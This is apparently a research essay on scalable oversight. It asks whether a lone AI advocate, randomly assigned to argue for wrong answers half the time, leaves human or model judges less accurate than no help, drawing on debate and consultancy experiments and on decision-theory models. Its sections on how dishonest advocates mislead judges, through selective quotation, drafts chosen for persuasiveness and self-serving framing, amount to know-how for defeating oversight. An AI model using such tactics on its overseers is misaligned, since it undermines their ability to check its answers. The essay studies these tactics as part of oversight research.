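# Whether a Persuasive Lone Advocate Leaves Judges Worse Off Than No Assistance

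## The lone-advocate setup and what counts as leaving a judge worse off

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how a person, or a weaker AI system, can check answers from a system that knows more than the checker does. The problem already arises in ordinary use, because language models give people derivations and audits they could not have produced themselves. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that reading such an argument does not settle whether to accept its conclusion. The problem also arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever rates well. Raters who cannot tell a true answer from a plausible false one will reward both.

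A lone advocate argues to a judge for one answer, with no opponent, and the judge, a person or a weaker model, then picks an answer. Hearing the system argue for its answer is the simplest help a judge can get. The oversight literature calls the speaker a consultant and the procedure consultancy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for a more elaborate method. It is also of interest in its own right because anyone deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in roughly the judge's position, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

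Several experiments have found that the judge is less accurate with a more persuasive advocate. Some have found that the judge does no better, or does worse, than with no advocate. The first finding does not imply the second, because a judge can lose accuracy as the advocate grows more persuasive and still do far better than alone.

### One session, step by step

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and used only science fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. In an invented example, a captain in one of these stories refuses to land on a planet, and the question is why. Answer A, which the story supports, is that she is hiding an infection in the colony. Answer B is that she is keeping the salvage for herself.

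The judge sees the question and both answers but never the story, and begins by writing down a probability for each answer, usually close to 50%. The advocate, who can read the whole story, is then randomly assigned one of the answers to defend. It writes an opening argument of up to 1,500 characters, of which 500 may be word-for-word quotation. The interface highlights real quotations, so the advocate cannot pass off an invented passage as real, though it can still lie in its own words. It can also quote selectively. If it is assigned B, the wrong answer, it might quote the line where the captain asks about salvage prices and leave out the quarantine notice.

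The judge responds with a revised probability and questions, such as whether anyone on board mentions illness, and the advocate replies. After each round, the judge either stops or takes a small penalty to continue. The judge's last probability is the verdict.

Later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds. With model judges, they ran each question twice, with the advocate arguing once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one. In one version for human judges, a language model questioned the advocate and the person only read the finished transcript.

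The advocate is wrong half the time because Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the system argues as hard for falsehoods as for truths. The even split also means that a judge who always trusts the advocate is right only half the time, and it gives an experiment as many dishonest cases as honest ones. Real systems are usually right more often than that. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, add that experiments that assign sides cannot test a common worry about deployment, that a judge who knows which answer the system really favours, and expects the system to be competent, will be biased by that knowledge alone.

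The usual comparison is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two advocates argue for opposite answers before the same judge, and each can expose what the other hides. A win for debate over consultancy is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kenton, Siegel and colleagues warn in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that an advocate who is wrong half the time is probably an easy baseline to beat. A harder baseline is double consultancy, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) defines as showing the judge two separate one-sided cases, one for each answer. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy must come from rebuttal.

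### The quantities

Unaided accuracy (*a*) is how often the same judge is right on the same questions with no advocate. The dishonest share (*p*) is the fraction of cases in which the advocate argues for the wrong answer, whether it was assigned that answer or chose it. In standard consultancy, *p* is one half.

Persuasiveness, which Khan and colleagues call the win rate, is how often the judge ends up with the advocate's answer, right or wrong. It is useful because researchers can compute it, and optimise an advocate for it, without knowing which answers are correct, but for the same reason a high win rate does not show that the judge is judging well.

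The information gap is whatever the advocate knows or can work out that the judge does not know and cannot work out. In the reading task, it is a text that only the advocate can read. Kenton and colleagues also tested mathematics, science and logic questions that judge and advocate both see in full, so any gap lies in skill. Without help, a judge who has never seen a story can do little more than guess, but a judge facing a general science question may already know the answer, so the advocate could make that judge less accurate.

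Two further rates measure how the advocate changes judges' answers. Among judges who are wrong on their own, the honest swing rate (*h*) is the fraction that an honest advocate moves to the right answer. Among judges who are right on their own, the dishonest swing rate (*d*) is the fraction that a dishonest advocate moves to the wrong answer.

Net harm means that accuracy with the advocate, averaged over honest and dishonest cases, is below unaided accuracy. Even when a dishonest advocate fools many judges, the gains from honest cases may outweigh the losses, depending on *p*, *a* and the two swing rates together.

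### Falling accuracy without harm, and harm without falling accuracy

The numbers below are invented. The advocate is wrong half the time, so accuracy with the advocate is the average of the honest and dishonest columns.

| Task and advocate | Unaided accuracy | Judge right, honest advocate | Judge right, dishonest advocate | Persuasiveness | Accuracy with advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, weak advocate | 50% | 80% | 70% | 55% | 75% |
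| Hidden story, strong advocate | 50% | 95% | 35% | 80% | 65% |
| General science, weak advocate | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| General science, strong advocate | 80% | 96% | 50% | 73% | 73% |

A plot of judge accuracy against advocate persuasiveness can mislead readers about whether an advocate helps, because it doesn't show how accurate the judge is alone. On the hidden story, the judge is ten points less accurate with the stronger advocate than with the weaker one, but still fifteen points more accurate than alone. On the science questions, accuracy rises from 70% with the weaker advocate to 73% with the stronger one, but both do net harm because the judge would have scored 80% alone.

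Part of the downward slope comes from the design. A judge who always sides with an advocate who is wrong half the time is right exactly half the time, so any accuracy above 50% has to fall eventually if persuasiveness keeps rising towards 100%. Khan and colleagues used that endpoint to anchor the line they fitted to their data. Accuracy in those data did fall as persuasiveness rose, but the averages they reported stayed above the unaided figures. How much worse off the judge is at the endpoint depends on *a*. A judge who would have scored 50% unaided loses nothing on average by always siding with the advocate, while one who would have scored 80% loses thirty percentage points.

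### What to compare the judge with

Everything about net harm therefore rests on a good estimate of unaided accuracy, and this is the number that experiments have handled least consistently.

The most direct method is to have judges answer the questions with no advocate. This is nearly ideal with a language model, because experimenters can give the same model the same question in separate runs without one affecting the other, as Kenton and colleagues did. Human judges remember the questions, so experimenters need either different people or different questions, and the two sets of people or questions have to be comparable. In Khan and colleagues, the unaided human score came from a separate experiment on 24 questions, while the main test used a batch of 47. Both batches passed the same selection rules, but some of the gap between the two scores could still come from a difference in difficulty.

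Judges' unaided accuracy also changes over time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters to check facts in AI-written sentences, some with an AI assistant and some without. The unaided raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and third waves, which the researchers attributed to practice. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, raters who saw its full reasoning, verdict and confidence did not differ significantly in accuracy from unaided raters in the second wave, but were less accurate than them in the third. Comparing experienced judges with a baseline measured when they were beginners can therefore hide harm from the assistance.

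The other common method compares the same judge's answers before and after advice. Researchers on advice-taking call this the judge-advisor system, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows its standard order of first answer, advice, final answer. This method shows which judges changed their answers, whereas a comparison with a separate unaided group shows only the net change in accuracy. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used it with claims about COVID-19, and their counts give both swing rates. Honest advocates won over 74.7% of the judges who had started wrong, and dishonest ones won over 50.7% of those who had started right. Accuracy still fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, chiefly because the dishonest advocates faced 140 judges who had started right, while the honest ones faced only 83 who had started wrong.

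The drawback is that writing down a first answer changes what people do next. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists an AI tool for reading X-rays and made eight of them commit to a provisional diagnosis before seeing its output. Those eight revised only 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the tool. Radiologists who saw its output from the start agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. So a before-and-after experiment probably understates how much an advocate would help or harm an uncommitted judge. It is hard to say by how much, because the tool offered flags and confidence scores but no arguments, and the COVID-19 judges changed their minds far more readily than the radiologists did.

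The effect of a lone advocate may also depend on who is in the sample. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic, which left room for accuracy to rise or fall. The human judges' accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75% after they heard a lone advocate, a change well within chance. The accuracy of a model judge with no planted belief dropped from 84.38% to 76.56%. The model's higher starting accuracy left much more room for a decline, though people and models also differ in many other ways.

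A judge given the full text supplies a ceiling. Falling short of it is no evidence of harm, since nearly anyone denied the story will do so. Combined with unaided accuracy it becomes useful, and Khan and colleagues report a ratio they call performance gap recovered:

(accuracy with advocate − unaided accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with full text − unaided accuracy)

A value of 1 means the advocate was as good as reading the story. A negative value is net harm.

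The simplest baseline is chance, but a judge who does better than chance with an advocate may still do worse than they would alone. Michael and colleagues compared their judges with chance. This was partly justified, because in 91% of their debates the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%. But people who feel unsure may still answer better than chance. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, unaided people scored 60% on questions from the same hard portion of QuALITY, perhaps because the wording of the answers hints at which one is correct.

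Recchia and colleagues also argue for a comparison with a judge who accepts whatever the system says. This judge scores 50% when the system is assigned the correct answer half the time. When the system picks its own answers, this judge's score matches the system's accuracy, which was 75% in their first study. The comparison shows whether a real judge's scrutiny improves on the system's accuracy, but not whether judges do better with the system than without it.

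### Confidence and time

A lone advocate can leave judges worse off without lowering their accuracy, by making them more confident in wrong answers. Among the judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 in Rahman and colleagues' study, those who were wrong both before and after a session with a lone advocate became 20.0% more confident on average, compared with 9.9% under debate. The researchers also computed a Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges with a lone advocate scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" to every claim.

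Confidence can rise without an advocate pressing a case. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants became surer of a model's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching them online. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this suppression occurred even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. Such effects leave judges worse off when a wrong verdict does more damage than no verdict, but a count of right answers won't show it.

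Time is another measure of whether a judge is left worse off. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, found that people reviewing court files with an AI assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than unaided reviewers, though that assistant supplied citations and did not argue a side. In consultancy, by contrast, the judge has to spend rounds getting evidence from someone who may be hiding it.

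Michael and colleagues combine accuracy, confidence and time in one score. It is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge finally gives the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% at the outset and stops scores −1. Giving the right answer 90% scores about −0.15 and giving it 10% scores about −3.3, so one confident mistake outweighs several confident successes. Judges facing human advocates picked the right answer 74% of the time and averaged −1.24. Sessions averaged four rounds, so the time penalty explains at most 0.2 of that. Without the penalty, these judges would still have scored no better than if they had said 50% at the outset and stopped.

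## When arithmetic and probability allow an advocate to lower accuracy

If accuracy is the only measure, advocates do net harm when they mislead more judges than they correct. Suppose 800 of 1,000 judges would be right on their own, and half of the judges hear an honest advocate while the other half hear a dishonest one. The honest advocate can correct at most the 100 of its 500 judges who would have been wrong, while the dishonest one can mislead up to 400 who would have been right. Advocates therefore raise overall accuracy only if honest ones correct wrong judges at more than four times the rate at which dishonest ones mislead right judges.

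### The change in accuracy

Honest cases make up a share 1 − *p* of the total. In a fraction 1 − *a* of them the judge would have been wrong alone, and the advocate corrects a fraction *h* of those judges. Dishonest cases make up the share *p*. In a fraction *a* of them the judge would have been right alone, and the advocate misleads a fraction *d* of those judges. Subtracting the losses from the gains gives

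change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*h*(1 − *a*) − *pda*

This formula, like the break-even and ceiling formulas below, is a derivation from the definitions and does not come from the literature.

This calculation assumes that judges who already agree with the advocate keep their answer. They usually do, but a weak defence of the right answer can make a judge doubt it, and a clumsy defence of the wrong one can reveal that it is wrong. Suppose the advocate defends the right answer half the time and judges score 80% alone. If weak defences lead 5% of the judges who agree with a correct advocate to abandon their answer, accuracy falls by another two points. If clumsy defences lead 5% of those who agree with an incorrect advocate to switch to the right answer, accuracy recovers by only half a point.

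The formula also assumes that dishonest cases are equally common among the questions the judge would get right and those the judge would get wrong. Random assignment makes this true on average, but an advocate that picks its own answers may be wrong on the same questions as the judge.

The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues provides a rough check on the formula. Using those judges' unaided accuracy and swing rates, and assuming an even split, the formula predicts that accuracy would fall by 1.1 points. It fell by 1.4. Slightly uneven assignment, or a few judges who moved away from the advocate's answer, could explain the difference.

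### Three factors

Net harm occurs when the losses exceed the gains. Dividing the losses by the gains turns this condition into a product of three ratios:

[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [*d* ÷ *h*] × [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] > 1

The ratio *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the odds that the advocate is arguing for the wrong answer. It equals 1 in standard consultancy and 1/9 for a system that is right 90% of the time.

The ratio *d* ÷ *h* measures the judge's discrimination. It is 0 if no dishonest advocate can mislead the judge, and 1 if the judge is as easy to mislead as to correct and so gains nothing from the content of the arguments.

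The ratio *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) is the odds that the judge is right alone, and it represents the information gap. The ratio is 1 when the gap is so wide that the judge can only guess between two answers. It rises as the gap narrows, reaching 4 when the judge is 80% accurate and 9 when the judge is 90% accurate.

For the COVID-19 judges, the product is 1 × 0.68 × 1.59, or about 1.08, just past the point where an advocate begins to lower accuracy. They discriminated fairly well, but they already knew enough that an advocate who was wrong half the time would make them less accurate overall.

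The next table shows how much discrimination a judge needs. Each entry is the highest *d* ÷ *h* that avoids net harm. If an entry is above 1, even a judge who is easier to mislead than to correct can break even.

| Unaided accuracy | Advocate wrong 50% of the time | Advocate wrong 25% of the time | Advocate wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
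| 80% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The factors are not independent. A judge who has never seen the story has little accuracy to lose, but also has little to check the advocate's claims against, so a wide information gap lowers *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) and probably raises *d* ÷ *h*. If the judge guesses when unassisted and believes everything the advocate says, both ratios are 1, and with an even split the advocate neither helps nor harms. On easier questions the effects may also work in opposite directions, since someone who is right because they know the subject should be harder to mislead than someone who guessed correctly. Measurement is needed to determine which effect is larger.

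### A worked example

Suppose *p* is 0.5, *h* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.3, so the advocate is twice as good at correcting judges as at misleading them. A judge who is 80% accurate alone gains 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6 points, and loses 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 12 points, so accuracy falls to 74%. With the same rates, the advocate raises the accuracy of a judge who is 50% accurate alone to 57.5%, because that judge gains 15 points and loses 7.5.

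Setting gains equal to losses and solving for *p* gives the break-even dishonest share:

*p* at break-even = *h*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*h*(1 − *a*) + *da*]

For the judge at 80%, this is 0.12 ÷ 0.36, or one third, so the advocate does net harm if it argues for the wrong answer in more than a third of cases. For the judge at 50%, the threshold is two thirds. Solving the equation for *a* shows that, with an even split and these swing rates, the advocate helps any judge who scores below about 67% alone and harms any who scores higher.

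An average over many questions can hide this. If an experiment contains equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy is 65% unaided and 65.75% with the advocate. Accuracy rises slightly overall, even though the advocate lowers it by six percentage points on half of the questions.

An advocate can also improve a judge's accuracy by less than simply accepting the advocate's answers would. If this advocate were wrong only 10% of the time, the judge who scores 80% alone would score 88.4% after hearing it, but 90% by accepting every answer without listening.

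### The ceiling in an even split

An advocate who argues for the wrong answer in half of all cases can win more than half only if judges make mistakes. If the advocate wins 80 of 100 cases, at least 30 of those wins are for wrong answers, because only 50 cases had the advocate arguing for the right one. The judges erred in those 30 cases, so their accuracy is at most 70%.

To put this generally, let *H* be the judge's accuracy in honest cases, *D* the accuracy in dishonest cases, and *w* the win rate. With an even split, accuracy is (*H* + *D*) ÷ 2, and the win rate is (*H* + 1 − *D*) ÷ 2, because the advocate wins a dishonest case whenever the judge gets it wrong. Adding the two gives

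accuracy = *H* + 0.5 − *w*

Since *H* cannot exceed 1, accuracy cannot exceed 1.5 − *w*. This limit matters when *w* is at least one half. Below one half, a different limit takes over because judges choose against the advocate more often than not. At a win rate of 100%, accuracy can be at most 50%, the endpoint that Khan and colleagues used for their fitted line.

When the win rate is near the middle of its range, the ceiling constrains accuracy only weakly. At a win rate of 60%, a judge could score anywhere from 10% to the ceiling of 90%. If accuracy fell from 75% to 65% while the win rate rose from 55% to 60%, the ceiling would explain none of the fall.

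Accuracy falls when an improved advocate gains more wins for wrong answers than for right ones. If advocates for right answers already win almost every case, nearly all further wins must be for wrong answers, and accuracy drops by about one point for each point the overall win rate rises. If advocates for right answers still have room to improve, a fall in accuracy must come from something about the advocates or the judge. Khan and colleagues found that selecting for persuasive arguments helped advocates for wrong answers more than advocates for right ones. They suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending incorrect ones, where the models were poor.

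We can also use the ceiling to establish net harm without knowing the swing rates. If 1.5 − *w* is below *a*, the judge must be less accurate with the advocate than alone. For a judge who would score 80% unaided, this happens at any win rate above 70%. For a judge who would score 60%, the win rate must be above 90%, and for one who would score 50%, no win rate is high enough.

These results all change for systems that are usually right. If the advocate is dishonest in a share *p* of cases and its win rate *w* is at least 1 − *p*, the judge's accuracy can be at most 2 − *p* − *w*. If the advocate always persuades the judge, the judge's accuracy equals the advocate's own, 1 − *p*.

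### Why an informed judge cannot lose on average

The arithmetic allows an advocate to lower a judge's accuracy overall, but it takes the swing rates as given. A long line of work in decision theory implies that a judge who understands the situation would never have swing rates that lead to this result.

Suppose a judge is 80% sure of answer A before the session. A quarter of the transcripts the judge might read would lower that to 40%, and the rest would raise it to about 93%. The average has to remain 80%, or the judge could have predicted the change and made it already. After the transcripts that lower confidence in A, the judge switches to B and is right 60% of the time instead of 40%. After the rest, the judge stays with A. Overall accuracy rises to 85%. If no transcript could push A below 50%, the judge would never switch, and accuracy would stay at 80%. Accuracy cannot fall, because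 the judge switches only when B is more likely to be right.

As a general principle, free information cannot make a decision worse on average, since the decision maker can always ignore it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument from a proof that I. J. Good published in 1967 back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The statistician David Blackwell extended it to comparisons between sources of information. He defined one source as more informative than another if, for any decision, a decision maker can achieve with it everything achievable with the other. Having no advocate is the least informative source possible. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when there are only two possibilities, as there are for the judge, sources can be compared using just the two kinds of error, which for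 a judge are accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines whether this holds only for neutral information, or whether an advocate with an agenda could exploit even a rational judge. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a courtroom judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

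The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if an investigation fully reveals who is guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 60, of whom 30 are guilty. Each of those 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge is indifferent, and in the model an indifferent judge convicts. Convictions therefore rise from 0 to 60 out of 100, even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

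The judge is right in 70 of the 100 cases with or without the investigation. Alone, the judge acquits everyone, correctly freeing the 70 innocent defendants and wrongly freeing the 30 guilty ones. With the investigation, the judge correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, but wrongly convicts the other 30. The prosecutor therefore gets 60 convictions instead of none, while the judge's accuracy stays the same. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the sender can do no better under other rules of communication, including ones that permit lying, provided the receiver still reasons correctly.

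A known risk of dishonesty does not change the conclusion. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a firm reads a central bank's report before deciding how much to invest. The report is genuine with some probability, and otherwise a political leader has chosen what it says. The firm cannot tell whether a report is genuine, much as a judge cannot tell whether an advocate has the right answer. But if the firm knows the probability, it can discount every report accordingly and, at worst, ignore them all.

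An informed judge can still lose accuracy as an advocate grows more persuasive. A judge who is right 80% of the time alone might reach 90% with a clumsy advocate whose dishonest cases are easy to spot, 85% with a better one, and 80% with one whose dishonest cases look just like its honest ones. An informed judge's accuracy falls no further than that. If accuracy does drop below the unaided level, the judge is therefore wrong about something or is not acting on what they know.

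### What the guarantee requires

The result holds on average, so an informed judge can still be unlucky in a particular session. It also does not count the time or points a judge may use up in each round, which can leave the judge worse off overall without making them less accurate.

Another exception comes from game theory. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) explains that extra information can hurt a player when other players respond to it, although it cannot hurt someone making a decision alone. An advocate is another player, so if the judge gained a new way of checking claims, the advocate might change its tactics and leave the judge worse off than before it adapted. The judge would still not be worse off than with no advocate. A lone advocate can only talk, not alter the question or the judge's own knowledge, so the judge can still secure *a* by disregarding it.

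The judge must know how the advocate behaves, and this requirement is hard to meet. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, show that information can have negative value for people who only partly know how a signal arises, depending on their attitude to unknown probabilities. They cite an experiment by Kops and Pasichnichenko in which information had negative value for most participants who disliked such uncertainty. This is evidence about how people value information and does not establish that they made more mistakes.

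Not knowing the dishonest share does not in itself harm a judge who is cautious about it. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, analyses decisions where the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single one. One rule he considers is to choose the policy with the best worst-case average. A person who settles on a policy before seeing the signal can choose to ignore it, so by that standard they cannot do worse than they would without it.

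For example, suppose a judge is right 80% of the time without help and knows only that an advocate, who gives no reasons, is wrong between 10% and 50% of the time. Always following the advocate could lower the judge's accuracy to 50%. A cautious judge therefore ignores the advocate and stays at 80%, missing at most the 10-point gain available if the advocate is right 90% of the time.

### Trusting an advocate too much

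A judge who is confident in a wrong estimate of how often the advocate is honest has no such protection. In the simplest case, the advocate states an answer without evidence or argument. Let *q* be the judge's estimate and 1 − *p* the true rate. The following model is again a derivation, and its numbers are invented.

When judge and advocate agree, the judge has no reason to change their answer. When they disagree, either the advocate is right and the judge wrong, which the judge thinks has a probability proportional to *q*(1 − *a*), or the reverse, with a probability proportional to (1 − *q*)*a*. The judge should follow the advocate if the first quantity is larger, which simplifies to *q* > *a*, meaning the judge believes the advocate is the more reliable of the two.

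A judge who always defers scores 1 − *p*, so deferring loses accuracy whenever *a* is higher than the true honest share. Net harm thus occurs when

*q* > *a* > 1 − *p*

With *a* = 0.8, *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5, the judge expects accuracy to rise from 80% to 90%, but it falls to 50%. The judge's only error is the value of *q*. In the earlier formula, *h* and *d* are both 1, so the change is 0.1 − 0.4, a loss of 30 percentage points.

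Too little trust does much less harm than too much. If the advocate is honest 95% of the time but the judge believes the figure is 70%, the judge keeps their own answers and stays at 80% accuracy. They miss a 15-point gain but do no worse than they would without the advocate. Only extreme distrust lowers accuracy. A judge who thought the advocate was honest less than 20% of the time would abandon a correct answer because the advocate endorsed it, which breaks the assumption that judges keep their answers when the advocate agrees with them.

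The loss of 30 points assumes that the judge is equally sure of every answer. Suppose instead that the judge is certain of half the answers, and right about all of them, and is 60% sure of the rest. Unaided accuracy is still 80%. A judge with *q* = 0.9 now defers only on the uncertain half and scores 50% there, for a total of 75%. The same misplaced trust therefore lowers accuracy by 5 points instead of 30. If the advocate were honest 90% of the time, this judge would score 95%. How well judges can tell what they know from what they are guessing may therefore matter as much as how much they trust the advocate.

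When the advocate also gives arguments, the judge needs to know how often a dishonest advocate can make a convincing case, as well as what share of advocates are dishonest. Suppose a judge who is right 80% of the time without help knows that half of advocates are dishonest, and adopts the advocate's answer whenever the case for it is convincing. Honest advocates convince 90% of the judges who would have been wrong. The judge believes that dishonest advocates succeed only 10% of the time, perhaps from experience with weaker ones. If that were true, following convincing cases would be the right policy. The table shows what happens as dishonest advocates improve and the judge's belief stays the same. The last column is for a judge who knows the true rate and chooses the better of two policies, following convincing cases or ignoring the advocate.

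| Dishonest advocates who make a convincing case | Persuasiveness with the mistaken judge | Accuracy of the mistaken judge | Accuracy of the informed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 85% | 85% |
| 22.5% | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| 60% | 83% | 65% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 53% | 80% |

Both judges get less accurate as persuasiveness first rises. At 22.5%, the informed judge starts ignoring the advocate, while the mistaken judge keeps listening and becomes less accurate than it would be with no advocate. Listening is sensible when advocates are weak but harmful when they are strong, and the mistaken judge sees only increasingly convincing cases. Feedback on which verdicts were wrong would help, and a mistaken judge that learned the procedure would eventually perform like the informed one.

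### When the advocate supplies the interpretation

So far the judge has interpreted the evidence independently, even if mistakenly. But advocates often supply an interpretation along with the evidence. A consultant in the reading task, for example, can quote a line about salvage prices and then explain what it implies about the captain's motives.

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) presents an economic theory of this kind of influence. The persuader offers a model, which is an account of how likely the known facts would be under each possible state of the world, but adds no new facts. The audience replaces its default interpretation with the persuader's model if that model makes the known facts more probable.

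Their main example is an investor considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially treats all values of the entrepreneur's chance of success as equally likely. In fact, that chance has been the same throughout, and on that assumption the record implies a 57% chance that the next company will succeed. The persuader argues that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the chance to 80%. The record has a probability of 8.3% under the persuader's account and 1.7% under the true one. The investor picks the false account because it makes the record five times as likely.

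This is a real objection to the value-of-information argument, which requires the judge to know how evidence relates to the truth. Here the investor gets that knowledge from the persuader, who has an interest in the outcome. The investor could ignore the persuader but sees no reason to, because the persuader's story has passed a test that looks reasonable. The test fails because it doesn't account for the fact that the persuader chose the story after seeing the record.

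Persuasion of this kind still has limits, because the audience will not accept a story that makes the facts less likely than their default interpretation does. In another example, a client named Pat believes that 20% of actively managed funds are good, and a broker points to one fund's high returns last year. Under Pat's default interpretation, the chance of seeing such returns is 35%. If the broker claims that high returns prove a fund is good, only 20% of funds should have high returns, so Pat finds the default more plausible. The broker can raise Pat's belief that the fund is good from 43% under the default to at most 57%, which is Pat's prior belief (20%) divided by the probability of the facts under the default (35%).

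The same limit applies to a judge who is 80% sure of the right answer and so gives the wrong one a 20% chance. An advocate can push the wrong answer past 50% only if the judge's own interpretation gave the evidence a probability below 40%. By this calculation, an advocate can mislead judges who find a quotation puzzling, but not those who can readily explain it themselves. A story the judges have never read probably contains many puzzling lines.

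More evidence does not reliably protect judges from a persuader. In the *Online Appendix* to their paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam simulated a persuader who can choose where the relevant part of a record begins. On average, the persuader could inflate beliefs more when the record was longer, because longer records contain more favourable runs to choose from. But the persuader's influence would fade as the record grew if they could discard only the first few entries.

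The appendix also divides the effect on the audience into two parts. The information component is the benefit of moving from the default interpretation to the true one, and it is never negative on average. The framing component is the effect of moving from the true interpretation to the one the persuader prefers, and it is never positive for the audience if the persuader could have persuaded them of the truth. An audience with no idea how to read the evidence may gain more from information than it loses to framing, but an audience that was already reading the evidence correctly can only lose. The economic theory and the net-harm formula therefore both imply that the judge at risk is the one who would have done well alone.

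How far this applies to a particular judge depends on some strong assumptions. People in the model cannot think of interpretations for themselves, and they do not discount a story because of who is telling it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam defend the second assumption with studies in which people made too little allowance for a persuader's incentives. They also consider a more sceptical audience, which requires stories from biased sources to fit the evidence better, and find that it can still be misled. Scepticism can even backfire by making the audience less responsive to all evidence, including good evidence.

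In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, a juror who is open to any interpretation of the evidence reaches the same verdict after hearing both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer as with no evidence at all. This happens because each lawyer can answer a damaging story with one that fits the juror's existing beliefs better. Such competition protects a juror whose first opinion was right but does not help one whose first opinion was wrong. Even that protection can fail if the prosecutor speaks first and the juror's beliefs shift before the defence replies, because the defence may then have no story that can win the juror back.

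## Experiments with language models as judges

Much of the worry about persuasive lone advocates comes from one set of experiments, in which Khan and colleagues made advocates progressively more persuasive and found that a language model judging them became less accurate. They also measured how well judges did alone, so the data can be used to check whether judges ever did worse with an advocate than without one.

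### A hidden story and the best of sixteen drafts

The questions came from the hardest part of QuALITY. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and fewer than half of those given 45 seconds had. The judge chose between the correct answer and the wrong one that readers had marked as the best distractor, so an advocate assigned the wrong answer had a plausible case to make. The advocate wrote up to 300 words a round, and the judge was told to trust only quotations that software had matched word for word to the story.

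The researchers used best-of-N sampling to make an advocate more persuasive. The advocate drafts N versions of an argument, a second model rates each draft without seeing the story, and the judge receives the draft rated most convincing. When the researchers measured the decline, GPT-4-Turbo both chose the drafts and acted as judge, so the selection favored arguments likely to persuade that particular model.

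As the number of drafts to select from (N) rose, advocates for wrong answers gained more than advocates for right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. But the averages show no net harm, even with the most persuasive advocate, GPT-4-Turbo with the best of sixteen drafts. The model judge scored 54% with that advocate and 48% with none, while human judges scored 78% and 60%.

The model judge's six-point gain is weak evidence by itself. It comes from only 47 questions, so the unaided score alone has a standard error of about seven points. A run with 400 questions and several judge models supports it better, since Khan and colleagues report that judges again did better with a lone advocate than with none. However, they also found that a stronger judge model was clearly more accurate than a weak one in debate, when working alone, and when given the story, but barely more accurate with a lone advocate.

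### Why people did better than the model

The human gain is three times as large, and it limits how much harm the dishonest advocates can have done. The 78% is an average of honest and dishonest cases, so even if people were right every time the advocate was honest, they must have been right in at least 56% of the dishonest cases. People scored 60% alone, so dishonest advocates lowered their accuracy by at most four points, assuming the two batches of questions were equally hard. The same reasoning puts almost no limit on the harm to the model judge, which could have averaged 54% while being right in as few as 8% of dishonest cases.

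The researchers recruited 30 people as judges, trained them, and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. Of the 16 who later filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. The model judges had weaknesses that an advocate could exploit. They favoured longer arguments and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. They were also overconfident, especially after hearing a lone advocate, so discarding their less confident verdicts did not leave a reliable set.

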